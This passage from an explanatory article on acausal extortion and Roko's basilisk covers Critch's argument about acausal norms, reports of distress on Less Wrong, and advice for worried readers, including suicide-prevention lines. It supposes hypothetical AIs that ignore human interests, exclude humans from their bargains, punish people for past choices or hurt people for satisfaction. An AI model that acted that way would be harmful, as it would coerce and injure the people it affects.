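Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked in the comments why civilisations would agree on norms instead of merging all their goals into one. He also suggested that most of the agents involved might be hostile AIs that other civilisations had created by accident. Critch answered that merging needs boundaries too, because each side has to decide how much to merge and guard against partners who exaggerate what they want. Another commenter doubted that these norms would matter while people are building advanced AI. Critch agreed, and his post says that AIs probably won't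 discover and obey the norms automatically.

The April 2026 post raises the more worrying possibility that the norms might protect only beings able to take part in the bargaining, and Critch's argument does not rule this out. Humans exclude other animals from their agreements on similar grounds, and a superintelligence could do the same to us.

His argument is still some comfort even if it doesn't cover every AI. An AI that ignores acausal reasoning has no reason to follow acausal norms, but it also has no acausal reason to punish Anna for a choice she has already made. The AIs that might have such a reason are also the most likely to consider what other agents would think of them. But none of this would restrain an AI that wants to hurt people for its own satisfaction.

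### Distress

Anna can argue calmly about these ideas with a friend, but they have badly frightened some people. Roko wrote in 2010 that someone at Yudkowsky's institute had worried about the argument so much that they had terrible nightmares. The person wanted to stay anonymous, so this is only a second-hand report.

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a Less Wrong moderator writes that about once a month the moderators hear from a new user who is afraid of Roko's argument or something like it. Other users explain why there is nothing to fear, and the new user often comes back with an exception that the explanation didn't cover. The moderator thinks many of these users are caught in a loop where seeking reassurance keeps the anxiety going. One reader commented that they still couldn't let the subject go after about ten months, and that Critch's argument, which the moderator had recommended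 as a comfort, had made the idea a bit scarier.

Critch had also heard from a few people that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames the habit of focusing on the worst cases. But the moderator knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't distressed by it.

We can't tell from these anecdotes how common the distress is, since the moderators' count leaves out frightened people who never post. Nor can we tell whether the ideas make people anxious or whether people who are already anxious fixate on them. The moderator guesses offhand that depression or anxiety that warrants medical help plays a part in more than 30% of cases where the worry lasts over a month.

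### What a worried reader has reason to do

A frightened person can do very little in response to these arguments, because nobody has sent her a message and there is no known demand for her to meet. She can decide about preservation as she would about any other medical or financial arrangement and, if she has a preference, write down her wishes and reasons. She can stop there, since she can't find out through more research what an AI that nobody has built will want.

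The moderator argues that if detailed thought about these threats were dangerous, more of it would make things worse, and if it isn't dangerous, worrying is mostly a waste of time. This overlooks that thinking could settle the question, but in the moderator's experience no explanation fully satisfies people who can't stop worrying. The post recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends, and a conversation or two with one friend with the aim of moving on. If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, it recommends professional help, and a commenter points out that a therapist can treat this anxiety without understanding acausal trade. The moderator doesn't claim to know what works best, having never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried.

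None of these arguments gives anyone a reason to end their life. The fear is about what might happen to people who have already died, so dying would not protect anyone from it. A person who doesn't want to be revived can decline preservation, tell her family, and go on living for as long as she can. Suicide would take away the rest of her life and cause terrible grief to the people who love her, all because of a guess about an AI that may never exist. It would also take away her chance to see the fear fade, as anxiety often does with time or treatment.

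Anyone who is thinking about suicide, because of these ideas or for any other reason, should tell someone they trust and contact a doctor or a crisis line straight away. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In the UK and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123.
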